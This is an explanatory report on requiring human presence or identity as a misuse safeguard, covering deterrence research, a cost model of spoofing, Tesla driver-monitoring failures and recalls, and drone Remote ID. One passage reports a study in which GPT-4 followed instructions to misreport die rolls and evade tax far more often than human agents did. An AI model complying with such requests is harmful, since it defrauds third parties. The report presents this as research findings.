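# Requiring human presence as a misuse safeguard for autonomous systems

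## What a human-presence requirement is and how it could stop misuse

A human-presence requirement is a rule or product feature that lets a machine act on its own only while a person is present, or only if a known person answers for it. Regulators and companies have attached such requirements to cars, drones and AI services, partly for safety and partly to make misuse harder. A Tesla, for example, will not drive itself out of a parking space unless it detects a suitable driver in the seat with the belt fastened, according to Tesla's owner's instructions, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. In the United States, drones that need registration must generally broadcast an identifier and the position of their control station or take-off point. This helps officials investigate flights that look unsafe, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's guide *Remote identification (Remote ID) is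 here*. Anthropic asks some users of its AI model Claude for a passport or other government photo ID before giving them access to certain capabilities, and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists preventing abuse among the reasons.

The car runs a presence check, which tests whether a person is physically or actively there while the system runs. It does not identify that person. The AI service runs an identity check, which establishes who a person or company is, usually once, before granting access. A passport scan on Monday therefore does not show who is typing on Friday. The drone's broadcast provides an accountability link, a record that lets investigators trace a system's act to a person or company afterwards. The broadcast contains no name or address, and according to the FAA's *Remote ID Talking Points* (2024), only the agency and the police can match its identifier to a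 person.

Real schemes often combine these. A broadcast that gives the operator's position also lets a police officer reach the operator while the drone is still in the air. An accountability link usually depends on an identity check, because a false name in the register can't be traced to the operator.

### Careless and malicious misuse

Careless misuse is use outside the permitted limits by someone who intends no harm, such as a driver who falls asleep while the car steers. Malicious misuse is use intended to harm, steal, smuggle or break the law. A driver who buys a gadget to silence the car's reminders is still a careless user, even though the deception is deliberate, because the driver wants a quieter trip home and intends no harm.

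A chime or a locked feature may be enough to stop a careless user, who has usually planned nothing, but a malicious user has a purpose, perhaps a budget, and time to look for a way around it. Much of the available evidence concerns careless users, and evidence that a check works on them is only weak evidence that it would stop malicious ones.

### Four ways a requirement could reduce misuse

A person who is present can intervene, as when a driver brakes or a drone pilot lands. This helps with careless misuse and malfunction, but only if that person wants to prevent the harm, so it doesn't help when the only person present is the attacker. An employee or accomplice who runs the machine for someone else's profit, however, may refuse. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, compared how readily people and AI models cheat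 on someone else's behalf. Participants wrote instructions for an agent that would report die rolls for money, with higher numbers paying more. When the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, human agents complied in 42% of cases and the language model GPT-4 in 93%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the work, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In a second task, about tax evasion, the rates were 26% and 61%. The models tested are now old and the gap may have changed, but replacing a human helper with a machine still removes a person who might have refused.

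Presence also means sharing the physical risk. Someone inside a car crashes with it, and someone standing near a drone can be seen, chased or hurt. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early survey of how criminals and states might exploit AI, describes the loss of this exposure as a danger in its own right. Automation can let an attacker act without being at the scene or looking at the victim, which increases anonymity and psychological distance. The survey compares this with the position of military drone operators, who sit far from the battlefield but still watch their targets, and who frequently develop post-traumatic stress. Someone using a fully autonomous weapon would not even have to watch the target.

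Köbis and colleagues measured how much distance of this kind changes behaviour when the stakes are small. In two of their experiments, with 597 and 801 participants, people reported ten die rolls and earned between one and six US cents for each. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reporting to a machine, vaguer instructions made it easier to get the machine to misreport rolls without explicitly asking it to. Honesty fell to about 75% when participants had to write explicit rules for the machine, to about 50% when they chose its training data, and to about 15% when they only turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

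This result is a problem for presence requirements, because the participants who used the dial were just as present as those who reported their own rolls. Doing the act themselves, or having to spell it out, seems to have kept people honest, and a rule that only requires a person to be present doesn't make them do either. The effect also depended on the interface. When participants wrote instructions for the die-roll task in ordinary language, Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. But across that task and the tax task, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports some evidence of greater unethical intentions when the agent was an AI.

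A check can also prevent some misuse simply because defeating it takes time, money or skill, and some people will not bother. The best-measured parallel comes from car theft. From October 1998 the European Union required every new passenger car to have an electronic immobiliser, which blocks the car's circuits unless the key is in the ignition, so a thief can no longer start the engine by joining wires. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, compared Dutch theft rates for cars built before and after the device became standard in each model. Their working paper put the overall fall in theft at about 50%. The published version, *The engine immobiliser*, lowered the estimate to 40% after allowing for thieves who moved on to unprotected cars. At 50 euros a device, and 34 devices for each theft averted, preventing one theft cost 1,700 euros.

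Farrell and Brown (2015) list signs that better car security reduced joyriding and other temporary theft faster and further than theft for resale, and that crime by adolescents fell disproportionately, as it would if novices give up more easily. This suggests that added effort deters committed offenders less than casual ones. Joyriding is still a crime, however, so the comparison maps only roughly onto malicious and careless misuse.

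Fear of being traced deters people who could easily carry out the act but do not want their name attached to it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* includes a fictional police report about an attack that investigators cannot trace to a person. A cleaning robot carrying a bomb kills a finance minister. Investigators trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, but the buyer paid cash and they have no further leads.

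The closest analogue with a measured effect is a 2005 Danish reform that let police add far more people to the national DNA database. Registration makes it more likely that traces at a crime scene will identify the offender, without changing the penalty or making the crime harder to commit. The share of charged offenders who entered the database rose from 4% to almost 40% within months. *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, by Anker, Doleac and Landersø, compares people charged shortly before and shortly after this increase. Registration cut reoffending within a year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42%. Over three years, a 1% rise in the chance of detection reduced crime by about 2.7%. First-time offenders responded more strongly, and there was no statistically significant effect for older offenders. The analogy is limited because offenders cannot change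 their DNA, whereas a drone's owner may be able to switch off a transmitter or register under another name.

### Certainty and severity

Decades of research in criminology suggest that the chance of being caught deters people more than the size of the punishment. In *Deterrence*, a review of this research, Daniel Nagin finds that the deterrent is specifically the certainty of apprehension, with little evidence about the later steps of conviction and sentence. In most of the studies he finds convincing, lengthening already long prison sentences had little or no effect. More visible policing did reduce crime. In one randomised experiment in Minneapolis, roughly doubling patrols at the worst addresses cut crime calls by 6% to 13%. Nagin attributes most of this to police acting as "sentinels", whose presence prevents the offence, and comparatively little to arrests. In *Criminal Deterrence*,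 a review of the economics literature, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) also find considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less that it responds to the severity of punishment, though they call the overall evidence for deterrence mixed.

Some findings in this literature apply directly to machines. Nagin recounts that when German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, street robbery rose sharply while fraud changed less. A visible guard protects against acts committed in the open, but much software misuse is more like fraud than robbery. Being caught must also have an unpleasant consequence, though it can be small. In an experiment on unpaid court fines, the threat of even a short jail stay was effective because it was nearly certain, an effect the researchers named "the miracle of the cells". The consequence need not come from a court, since arrest alone can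 damage a person's standing with family and employers. Finally, people act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the real one, so a check that nobody has heard of will not discourage people even if it catches some. Tyler (2024), reviewing studies of perceived risk, ranks likelihood first, speed of punishment second and severity last.

### Three ways round

Spoofing means feeding a check false evidence so that it passes. A stand-in is a real person whose presence or identity someone else borrows, rents or steals to pass the check. Substitution means using a system that does not have the check. Car thieves tried a version of each against the immobiliser, with different results.

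At first, the electronics of the engine immobiliser were close to impossible to defeat. Thieves learned to reprogramme a car's engine management and start the car without the original key only about ten years after the device appeared. Van Ours and Vollaard note that this took preparation and technical knowledge, which is a hurdle for occasional offenders in particular. But spoofing methods can become cheap once somebody packages the knowledge and sells it. The buyer then needs no skill, and even a careless user may find the purchase worthwhile.

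Stealing the key was the thieves' nearest equivalent to using a stand-in. They took keys from showrooms, from jackets in restaurants and from homes. Because the key was genuine, the immobiliser worked as designed and still let the thief start the engine. Better sensors do little against a stand-in, because a camera can match a passport to the person in front of it but can't detect that the person is lending their identity to someone else. The remedy has to be something other than sensing, such as holding the lender responsible for what the borrower does.

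Thieves could switch to older cars without immobilisers. Van Ours and Vollaard estimate that cars with the device as standard had a 72% lower risk of theft, while the risk for unprotected cars rose by about 26%, though they consider the second figure imprecise. Russell Webster, who writes on drugs and crime, summarises a British Home Office study that compared countries. It found that immobilisers had a limited effect while thieves could still turn to older cars, and a pronounced one once most cars had the device. The Home Office report, *Reducing criminal opportunity*, attributes between 25% and 50% of the fall in stolen vehicles up to 2013 to immobilisers.

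Owners eventually scrap old cars, so the supply of cars the rule didn't cover shrank over time. Autonomous systems may not follow that pattern. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* noted in 2018 that other developers reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks, and that software is far easier to obtain than hardware. If copies without the presence check keep circulating, the supply of substitutes can grow while the rule is in force.

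### A simple cost model

The following model is an illustration and all its numbers are invented. Suppose a person gains a benefit B from misusing a system. Three routes are open:

- misuse it openly, at an expected cost of pL, where p is the chance of being caught and L the penalty in money terms;
- spoof the check, at a cost of s + qL, where s is the price of the spoof and q the chance of being caught despite it;
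- use an unchecked substitute, at an extra cost of t.

The person goes ahead if B is larger than the smallest of the three. Hiring a stand-in is an example of the second route, where s is the stand-in's fee.

Let B be $200, p be 0.3 and L be $5,000, and assume for the moment that any substitute costs far more than $200.

| Route | Values | Expected cost | Does a $200 user go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
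| Open misuse | p = 0.3 | $1,500 | No |
| Spoof that rarely fails | s = $30, q = 0.01 | $80 | Yes |
| Spoof that fails more often | s = $30, q = 0.05 | $280 | No |

Once a $30 spoof exists, the high expected cost of open misuse no longer matters. Deterrence then depends on the chance q of catching people who use the spoof, and a q of only 0.034 raises their expected cost to $200. If q stays at 0.01, reaching $200 would require raising the penalty L to $17,000 or the price of the spoof to $150. If an unchecked substitute then becomes available for an extra $100, a user who values the misuse at $200 will go ahead whatever the values of q and L, because the cheapest route no longer passes through the check.

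In this calculation, doubling the chance of being caught has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Durlauf and Nagin, who use the same symbols p and L, hold the product pL constant to compare certainty with severity, and research on deterrence suggests that real people do not treat the two alike. The economist Gary Becker had already shown in 1968, in a passage that Anker and colleagues quote, that offenders who like risk respond more to a rise in the chance of detection than to an equal percentage rise in the penalty. Raising q is therefore probably more effective than raising L, provided that users know about it, because they respond to the p and q they perceive.

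The model applies to people who weigh costs before they act. A driver who falls asleep hasn't weighed any, so an alarm or a car that slows down and stops is what helps. Someone who values the outcome at $100,000 would not be deterred by any of the three figures in the table, or even by a perfect detector, because open misuse costs only $5,000 when p is 1. A much larger penalty might deter that person, but it is unlikely to deter someone who lives beyond the reach of the courts or does not expect to survive the act. To stop people like these, a requirement has to physically prevent the act or put someone nearby who can.

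## Driver monitoring in cars that still need a driver

Carmakers build presence checks mainly for careless drivers. A person who wants to run someone over can do it while watching the road with both hands on the wheel, and would pass any test of attention. The record of driver monitoring is therefore evidence about careless misuse.

Most of that record concerns Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises at all times. UNECE (2024), the United Nations commission whose vehicle rules apply across Europe and in many other countries, explains that such a system can perform only parts of the driving, and that the driver must do the rest and monitor both the system and the surroundings. Tesla sells two of these systems: Autopilot, which steers within a lane and keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which can also obey traffic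 signals and change lanes. UN Regulation 171 (EUR-Lex) treats these systems as help for the driver and never as a replacement, so the human remains responsible for controlling the car.

Unlike a driverless taxi, a Level 2 car depends on its driver's attention, yet it gives the driver less and less to do. Studies have found people notoriously poor at "passive vigilance", or staying alert with nothing to do, according to Marquette University Law School's *A Glimpse into Tesla’s New “Full Self Driving” Technology* (2022). InsideEVs' *Man Goes On Road Trip In Tesla* reports that partial automation can also lull drivers into a complacency that slows their reactions when the car needs them, and that many drivers overestimate what Level 2 systems can do.

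### What the sensors measure

Tesla's original check uses a sensor that measures the turning force, or torque, on the steering wheel. A resting hand usually applies a little torque, but so does any object that is heavy enough. Software can't tell from torque alone whether a hand or a weight is applying it, or whether the driver is watching the road or reading. The check can also miss a driver who is holding the wheel, because a light, even grip applies almost no torque. According to Marquette University Law School, the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated several fatal Tesla collisions and found hand detection inadequate as a test of attentiveness.

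Seat sensors register weight, and belt sensors register a closed buckle. Together they can usually rule out an empty seat, but the belt sensor alone can't, because a belt can be buckled with nobody in it. Neither sensor shows whether the occupant is awake.

A cabin camera comes closest to measuring attention. Software estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing, so it can detect a driver who is looking down at a phone. It works less well when the driver's eyes are hidden, for example by sunglasses. How well the system monitors the driver then depends largely on whether the carmaker has it issue a warning or fall back on the wheel sensor. Even perfect gaze tracking would miss some inattention, because a driver can stare at the road while thinking about something else.

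Carmakers' systems respond very differently when the driver camera's view is blocked. In tests of 14 systems, engineers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, covered the camera or the driver's face. Two Ford systems issued an alert immediately and BMW's did not react, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). The Mercedes-Benz system had no driver camera. Both the BMW and the Mercedes could detect that the driver's hands had left the wheel, but the Ford systems did not detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else, which the engineers simulated with a foam block about the size of a phone.

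### The test for Level 3 cars

A Level 3 car drives itself under set conditions, so its driver may stop watching the road but must be ready to take back control. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how such a car must check that the driver is available. The regulation covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency states in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* that the system performs the driving task instead of the driver on these roads.

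The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened. The car must also have detected at least two separate signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. The regulation's examples are use of a control that only the driver operates, blinking, eye closure, and conscious movement of the head or body. If the car can't find two, the following sequence begins.

| Situation | What the car must do |
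|---|---|
| Fewer than two signs of availability in 30 seconds | Warn the driver immediately |
| The warning has continued for 15 seconds | Issue a takeover request, if it has not already done so |
| The driver has left the seat for more than one second, or unbuckled | Issue a takeover request |
| 4 seconds into a takeover request | Escalate the request by now, adding a vibration or similar physical signal |
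| 10 seconds into a takeover request | Earliest point at which the car may begin to stop itself, except after a severe failure |

Once that last step begins, the car switches on its hazard lights, brakes gently and stops unless the driver takes over. The driver cannot turn the system back on until they restart the engine.

Under these limits, a driver who falls asleep just after giving the last sign of availability could sleep for 30 seconds before the warning, 15 more before the takeover request and at least 10 more before the car starts to stop. At 130 km/h, the car covers about two kilometres in those 55 seconds. This delay is tolerable only because the car is driving itself. The driver of a Level 2 car may have to intervene within a few seconds, so a check with the same timing would be nearly useless.

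The regulation also distinguishes availability from attentiveness. A driver who is reading a book and blinking normally could pass the availability test, as intended. When the driver takes over by steering, the car must check that they are attentive, which means looking at the road or mirrors, or having turned their head towards the driving task. UNECE also requires the car to issue the same warning as for an unavailable driver if it can monitor fewer than two signs of availability. This prevents drivers from evading the test by blocking a sensor, unless the car can still monitor two other signs.

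### Weights, an empty seat and doll heads

Tesla owners first tricked the system that checks for hands on the steering wheel. One company sold the Autopilot Buddy as a "nag reduction device" that stopped the car from warning drivers whose hands were off the wheel. In June 2018 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. NHTSA regulates add-on devices as motor vehicle equipment, and it gave the company ten days to certify that it had ended all US marketing and sales (NHTSA, 2018). Acting against one seller is easier than finding thousands of buyers. Under the cost model, taking the best-known product off the market could raise the price of a spoof. But knockoffs persisted, according to Electrek's *Tesla's self-driving safeguards fooled by $30 doll heads*.

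Three years later, Consumer Reports (2021) showed that a Tesla would drive even with nobody in the driver's seat. On a closed half-mile track, its engineer Jake Fisher started Autopilot in a Model Y, left the belt buckled and a small weight on the wheel, and moved over to the passenger seat. The car drove up and down the lane repeatedly, at no more than 30 mph, without giving a warning. The seat contained a weight sensor for the airbags and belt reminder, but Autopilot did not use it to check for a driver. The three obstacles were a wheel sensor, a belt switch and a door switch, and one person could get past all of them within minutes. The test involved one car and two trained test drivers, so it can't establish how often owners did the same thing.

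At the time, Tesla used the Model Y's cabin camera to record clips around crashes and emergency braking, but not to monitor the driver in real time. According to an update from Consumer Reports, the owner of a new Model Y posted release notes in May 2021, about a month after the test, stating that the camera could now detect inattentiveness and alert the driver. Owners then moved from spoofing the wheel to spoofing the camera. They have used sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves, according to Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*.

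The doll heads received the most attention. In June 2026 Electrek reported that sellers on Chinese shopping sites were offering small plastic heads, some modelled on celebrities, for $20 to $50. Others sold screens that displayed blinking eyes. The evidence that these products work is thin. It consists of sellers' listings, buyers' reviews and one Model 3 owner who reportedly drove for 30 minutes without an alert, a story Electrek took from Digital Trends. Electrek's account included no controlled test of the heads and no comparison with a drive in which the owner was equally inattentive but had no doll head. It is also unknown how many people bought one.

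The evidence is firmer that many owners will pay to get around a restriction. Electrek reports that Tesla recently acted against more than 100,000 cars whose owners had fitted devices to unlock FSD in countries that had not approved it. That restriction depends on the country, not the driver's attention, so the figure doesn't show how many people fool the camera.

### Crashes by drivers who had passed the check

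When a check requires too little of drivers, they can get past it without a gadget. NHTSA documented this in investigation EA22002, which ran from June 2022 to April 2024 and covered about two million Teslas. The investigation grew out of an earlier inquiry into Tesla crashes at emergency scenes.

Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. For 446 of them, from January 2018 to August 2022, they used detailed evidence such as onboard video, crash recorders and data logs. For the other 510, from the following year, they relied primarily on Tesla's own accounts, with video and logs for only a portion, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The second batch led them to similar conclusions. They set aside 489 crashes in all, most often because the other vehicle was at fault, the data was insufficient or Autopilot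 turned out to be irrelevant. Among these were 75 crashes with test versions of FSD. The remaining 467 formed three groups:

- in 211 crashes the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity;
- in 145 the car lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left the roadway;
- in 111 the driver appeared to have switched off the automatic steering by accident, often while the cruise control kept running, and the car drifted off the road.

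NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation, identifies at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. All 13 were collisions with something in the car's path, and they killed 14 people.

To judge whether a driver could have reacted, the investigators measured how long the hazard had been in view. They had enough data to do this for 109 of the frontal crashes. The hazard was visible for ten seconds or more in 19 of them, for five to ten seconds in 40, for two to five seconds in 42 and for less than two seconds in 8. So in 59 cases, a little over half, the driver had at least five seconds, or roughly 150 metres at motorway speed. In a related set of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

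One of these crashes happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. A Model Y travelling at highway speed struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. The investigators inspected the car and the site and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the trailer in time to avoid it. Four months earlier, another Model Y had hit a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina.

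The drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's pre-recall monitoring criteria, which matters more for presence requirements than the crash totals do. The car had evidence that a person was there, and that evidence was probably correct in most cases, but it did not show that the person was watching. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's warnings did not adequately keep drivers' attention on the road.

Autopilot's steering design may have made matters worse. When a driver tried to adjust the course by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, whereas the competing systems that NHTSA tested paused and resumed by themselves. Tesla also required drivers to apply some force to the wheel to show that they were paying attention, even though too much force would turn the steering off. Of the 55 accidental override crashes that investigators examined in detail, 43 happened within five seconds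 of the override. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it thought the name was likely to make people trust the system too much, and it called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak monitoring with permissive automation.

The crashes NHTSA collected don't include cases in which a warning got the driver's attention in time to prevent a crash. The investigation therefore supports the finding that the old check missed some inattentive drivers, but it can't show what share of all inattentive drivers the check caught.

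### The recall and its follow-up

Tesla filed a recall, numbered 23V838, on 12 December 2023. In the filing it accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update in five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

- an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two, which also makes an accidental steering override switch off the cruise control, so that the car slows noticeably;
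- stricter attention requirements when the car approaches traffic lights or stop signs away from highways;
- closer monitoring in the moments after the driver turns Autopilot on;
- a one-week suspension of Autopilot for repeated inattention;
- larger warning text, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y.

The suspension locks a driver out of Autopilot for a week. A driver can receive a strike when an alert escalates or when warnings for inattention become frequent. Three strikes force Autopilot to disengage, and the suspension follows after three or five such disengagements, depending on whether the car has a cabin camera available. On that description, a driver could collect at least nine strikes before being suspended. The penalty is small and automatic, which is consistent with research on deterrence, but it only affects drivers whose inattention the car detects. It also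 gives habitual offenders a new reason to buy a device that fools the monitoring.

On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a follow-up, RQ24009, to find out whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, none with a recorded injury. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip and five involved an accidental override. The remedy therefore did not eliminate the problem. These crashes can't show whether it reduced the problem, because some 1.8 million cars had received the update by about the same date and NHTSA did not report how far they had driven.

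NHTSA's test centre also obscured the camera and compared the cars before and after the update, but could not identify a difference in when the warnings began. This was a preliminary test of one feature, and it did not cover the strikes or the suspension. Still, it suggests that the recall did not bring earlier warnings for drivers who blocked the camera. A Level 3 car that needed the camera for one of its two signs that the driver was available would have had to warn such a driver immediately.

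NHTSA also objected that the one-pull option was not the default on cars updated in the field, and that a driver could switch it off, even while driving. Tesla had since changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after activation, which raised doubts about whether the remedy would last. Tesla had also issued separate updates for skidding and for certain collisions in turning lanes, and NHTSA wanted to know why these were not part of the recall.

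The query appears to be still open in December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began, and NHTSA does not seem to have published a decision to close or upgrade it. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or nearly 99%, as having received the update, so the remedy should by now be having whatever effect it can have at its present strength.

### How other carmakers compare

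Tesla's monitoring was weak even for an industry with low standards. In March 2024, IIHS rated one of 14 Level 2 systems acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. The selection below comes from the full IIHS results by category.

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable |
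| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good |
| Nissan ProPILOT with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal |
| BMW Active Driving Assistant Pro | Poor | Marginal | Poor | Acceptable |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Acceptable |
| Tesla FSD (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable |

None of the 14 systems earned a good rating for driver monitoring. Tesla's scores are for software from before the recall. The overall rating also covers features that have little to do with detecting a driver, such as whether the system will run with automatic emergency braking switched off, which helps explain why Ford could lead on monitoring and still get a poor overall rating.

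To satisfy IIHS, a car should begin a combined alert, such as sound and light, within 10 seconds of the driver disengaging. It should add a third kind of alert or start an emergency slowdown before 20 seconds, and the slowdown should begin within 35 seconds. In one test the Lexus began its alerts after four seconds and slowed after 16. Seven systems had not produced a combined alert after 15 seconds. If the driver ignores every alert, the car should also call for help and disable the automation for the rest of the drive. Only GM's system met all the emergency requirements.

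The limits, even the IIHS one, work better for long lapses of attention than for short ones. In NHTSA's data, the hazard was visible for less than ten seconds in 90 of the 109 frontal crashes. If a driver looks away just before a stopped lorry comes into view, an alert that starts ten seconds later may be too late. But a driver who has been asleep or absorbed in a phone for a minute would have received several warnings before the lorry appeared.

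IIHS rated the design of these systems and did not measure whether drivers of better-rated cars look at the road more. It says there is little evidence that partial automation as a whole makes driving safer. The European crash-testing programme Euro NCAP was due to include driver monitoring in its requirements from 2023, according to Consumer Reports, which urged the US regulator to do something similar. Such schemes give carmakers an incentive to fit the equipment. Researchers have studied the effect of lockouts on drivers' habits more directly with alcohol interlocks.

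### Sleeping drivers in 2026

By September 2026 NBC News had identified 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them posted that year. It also found 13 citations issued to drivers in California, and one owner who admitted to sleeping while the system ran. "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away," the owner told NBC, as quoted by Popa. If that attitude is typical, improving the automation makes the presence check both more necessary and less welcome. In November police in Ottawa stopped a Model Y whose driver had their eyes closed and their hands off the wheel. The driver was fined 490 Canadian dollars, according to *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026).

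Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, raised the videos in a letter to the US transportation secretary. He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated the cabin camera when something obstructs it or when the driver wears sunglasses or a hat, and what findings would lead the agency to order a recall. His office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026) gives 30 September as the deadline for a written response. No reply appears to be public. NHTSA has two larger investigations of FSD under way, but they mainly concern how the car drives. One is about poor visibility and the other is about traffic violations.

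Tesla says both of its systems require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel (Shepardson, 2026, *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*). But many owners said the systems let them take their hands off for extended periods. According to Carscoops, Tesla has strengthened some parts of its monitoring, and current versions of FSD are meant to stop the car if the driver is unresponsive.

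Tesla has relaxed other monitoring requirements, or promised to. In August 2025 the company and its representatives announced that a coming update would reduce the need for driver attention and that development was heading towards fewer "nags". The head of NHTSA's defects office, Topka (2025), cited both statements in a message to the company. Her main concern was a new feature that recommended FSD to drivers who seemed drowsy, reportedly with the on-screen text "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". She objected that a Level 2 system needs continuous supervision, which a drowsy driver may be unable to provide. The feature uses the presence check oddly, treating evidence that the driver is unfit to supervise as a reason to offer more automation.

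European regulators have meanwhile required drivers to pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch on FSD. The quiz may correct a driver who overestimates the system, but it can't keep that driver awake on later drives. The Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD in April 2026 under UN Regulation 171, after 18 months and 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe. Five other countries accepted the Dutch certificate without tests of their own, Popa reports. The assessment behind the approval is confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders can't see how the monitoring performed.

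### Counts without a denominator

These figures don't measure how common sleeping at the wheel is, or whether it is becoming more common. There are 17 videos from 2026 and 26 from all earlier years combined, but the apparent increase may be due to more people using FSD or more of them filming, and some of the videos may be jokes. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many hours people drove with the system on and in how many of those hours somebody slept, and the videos provide neither number.

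Crash counts have the same weakness. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance reached a record 236 in July 2026, four of them fatal. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three fatal crashes from partly redacted federal records. If the distance people drove with these systems had doubled over the same period, the crash rate could have fallen despite the record number of crashes. A report that the system was on also doesn't establish that the driver was inattentive.

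Tesla's own statistics have a denominator but raise other doubts. The Miami Herald reports that the company's leaders have claimed FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers, and that researchers whom Reuters interviewed said Tesla exaggerates. A letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) released in June calls the analysis behind the claims weak and misleading. Tesla's published rates typically count only crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device, and according to NHTSA, only 18% of crashes that US police record set off an airbag. Tesla's cars may also fail to report a crash if there is no mobile signal or if the impact breaks the antenna. In any case, a comparison with human drivers would measure the car and its supervisor together, so it would not show how much the monitoring contributes.

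The data that could settle this exists, or once did. In its May 2024 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly distance driven with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the recall update, as well as the number of warnings the cars had displayed and the dates of every strike and suspension. An analyst could use this data to compare crash rates before and after the update, and to check whether drivers received fewer strikes after a suspension.

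## Drone Remote ID: who complies and whether operators are found

Unlike a car's driver, a drone's operator may be out of sight or several streets away. FAA officials consider finding the operator one of the biggest challenges for police responding to a drone incident, according to *Drones* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress. The United States uses Remote ID to address this problem. Remote ID can reduce misuse only if police find operators or operators expect to be found, because it does not test whether the operator is paying attention or prevent any flight.

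### What a drone must broadcast

The Remote ID rule, Part 89 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers every drone that needs registration. The FAA published the final version in the Federal Register (2021). Owners do not have to register a drone weighing 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less if they fly it only for recreation, but the same drone needs registration if anyone flies it commercially. This distinction often confuses people, according to the drone lawyers at Rupprecht Law.

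From take-off to shutdown, a drone with Remote ID sends a short message at least once a second, usually over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The message contains an identifier, a timestamp, the drone's position, altitude and speed, and a position for the operator. Most phones within range can receive it (Wallace, Rice, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis*). The FAA can look up the name registered to an identifier and give it to police and security agencies on request.

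Operators can comply in three ways.

| Way to comply | What the broadcast shows about the operator | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Remote ID, built in by the manufacturer | Current position of the control station | The position must be accurate to within 100 feet |
| Add-on broadcast module | Take-off point only | The operator must be able to see the drone throughout the flight |
| No equipment, inside an FAA-Recognized Identification Area | Nothing | The operator must be in the same area as the drone |

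Only recognised community groups and educational institutions can ask the FAA to designate one of these areas, so most are flying fields for clubs and schools.

Built-in Remote ID is much more useful to a police officer than a module. According to CustomsMobile's copy of Part 89, the control station position it broadcasts has to match the location of the person handling the controls, so an officer with a receiver can walk towards that person even if they move. To find the operator of a drone with a module, the officer has only the takeoff location, which the operator may have left. eCFR's *Minimum message elements broadcast by remote identification broadcast modules* specifies that the module also transmits its own serial number. Because an owner can move the module between drones, this number points to the owner but doesn't identify the aircraft.

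Commercial operators must also keep their drones in sight, or have an observer do so, whichever equipment they use. This rule is itself a presence requirement, and most operators do seem to stay close. Half of the messages that Wallace and colleagues recorded came from drones flying below 400 feet and within about 185 metres of the operator. Only 0.5% came from drones more than a nautical mile away.

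### Why the network version was dropped

The FAA's original proposal, from December 2019, would have required drones to report over the internet as well. Each drone would have sent its data to a service provider, typically through the mobile network, and anyone online could potentially have looked it up. GAO reports that when the FAA issued the final rule, it acknowledged that it had not anticipated many of the difficulties with this plan. Wallace and colleagues report that there was also significant public opposition. The FAA defended the broadcast-only version as cheaper and simpler. It also argued that local broadcasts work without an internet connection and are less vulnerable to an attack or outage that disables the whole system.

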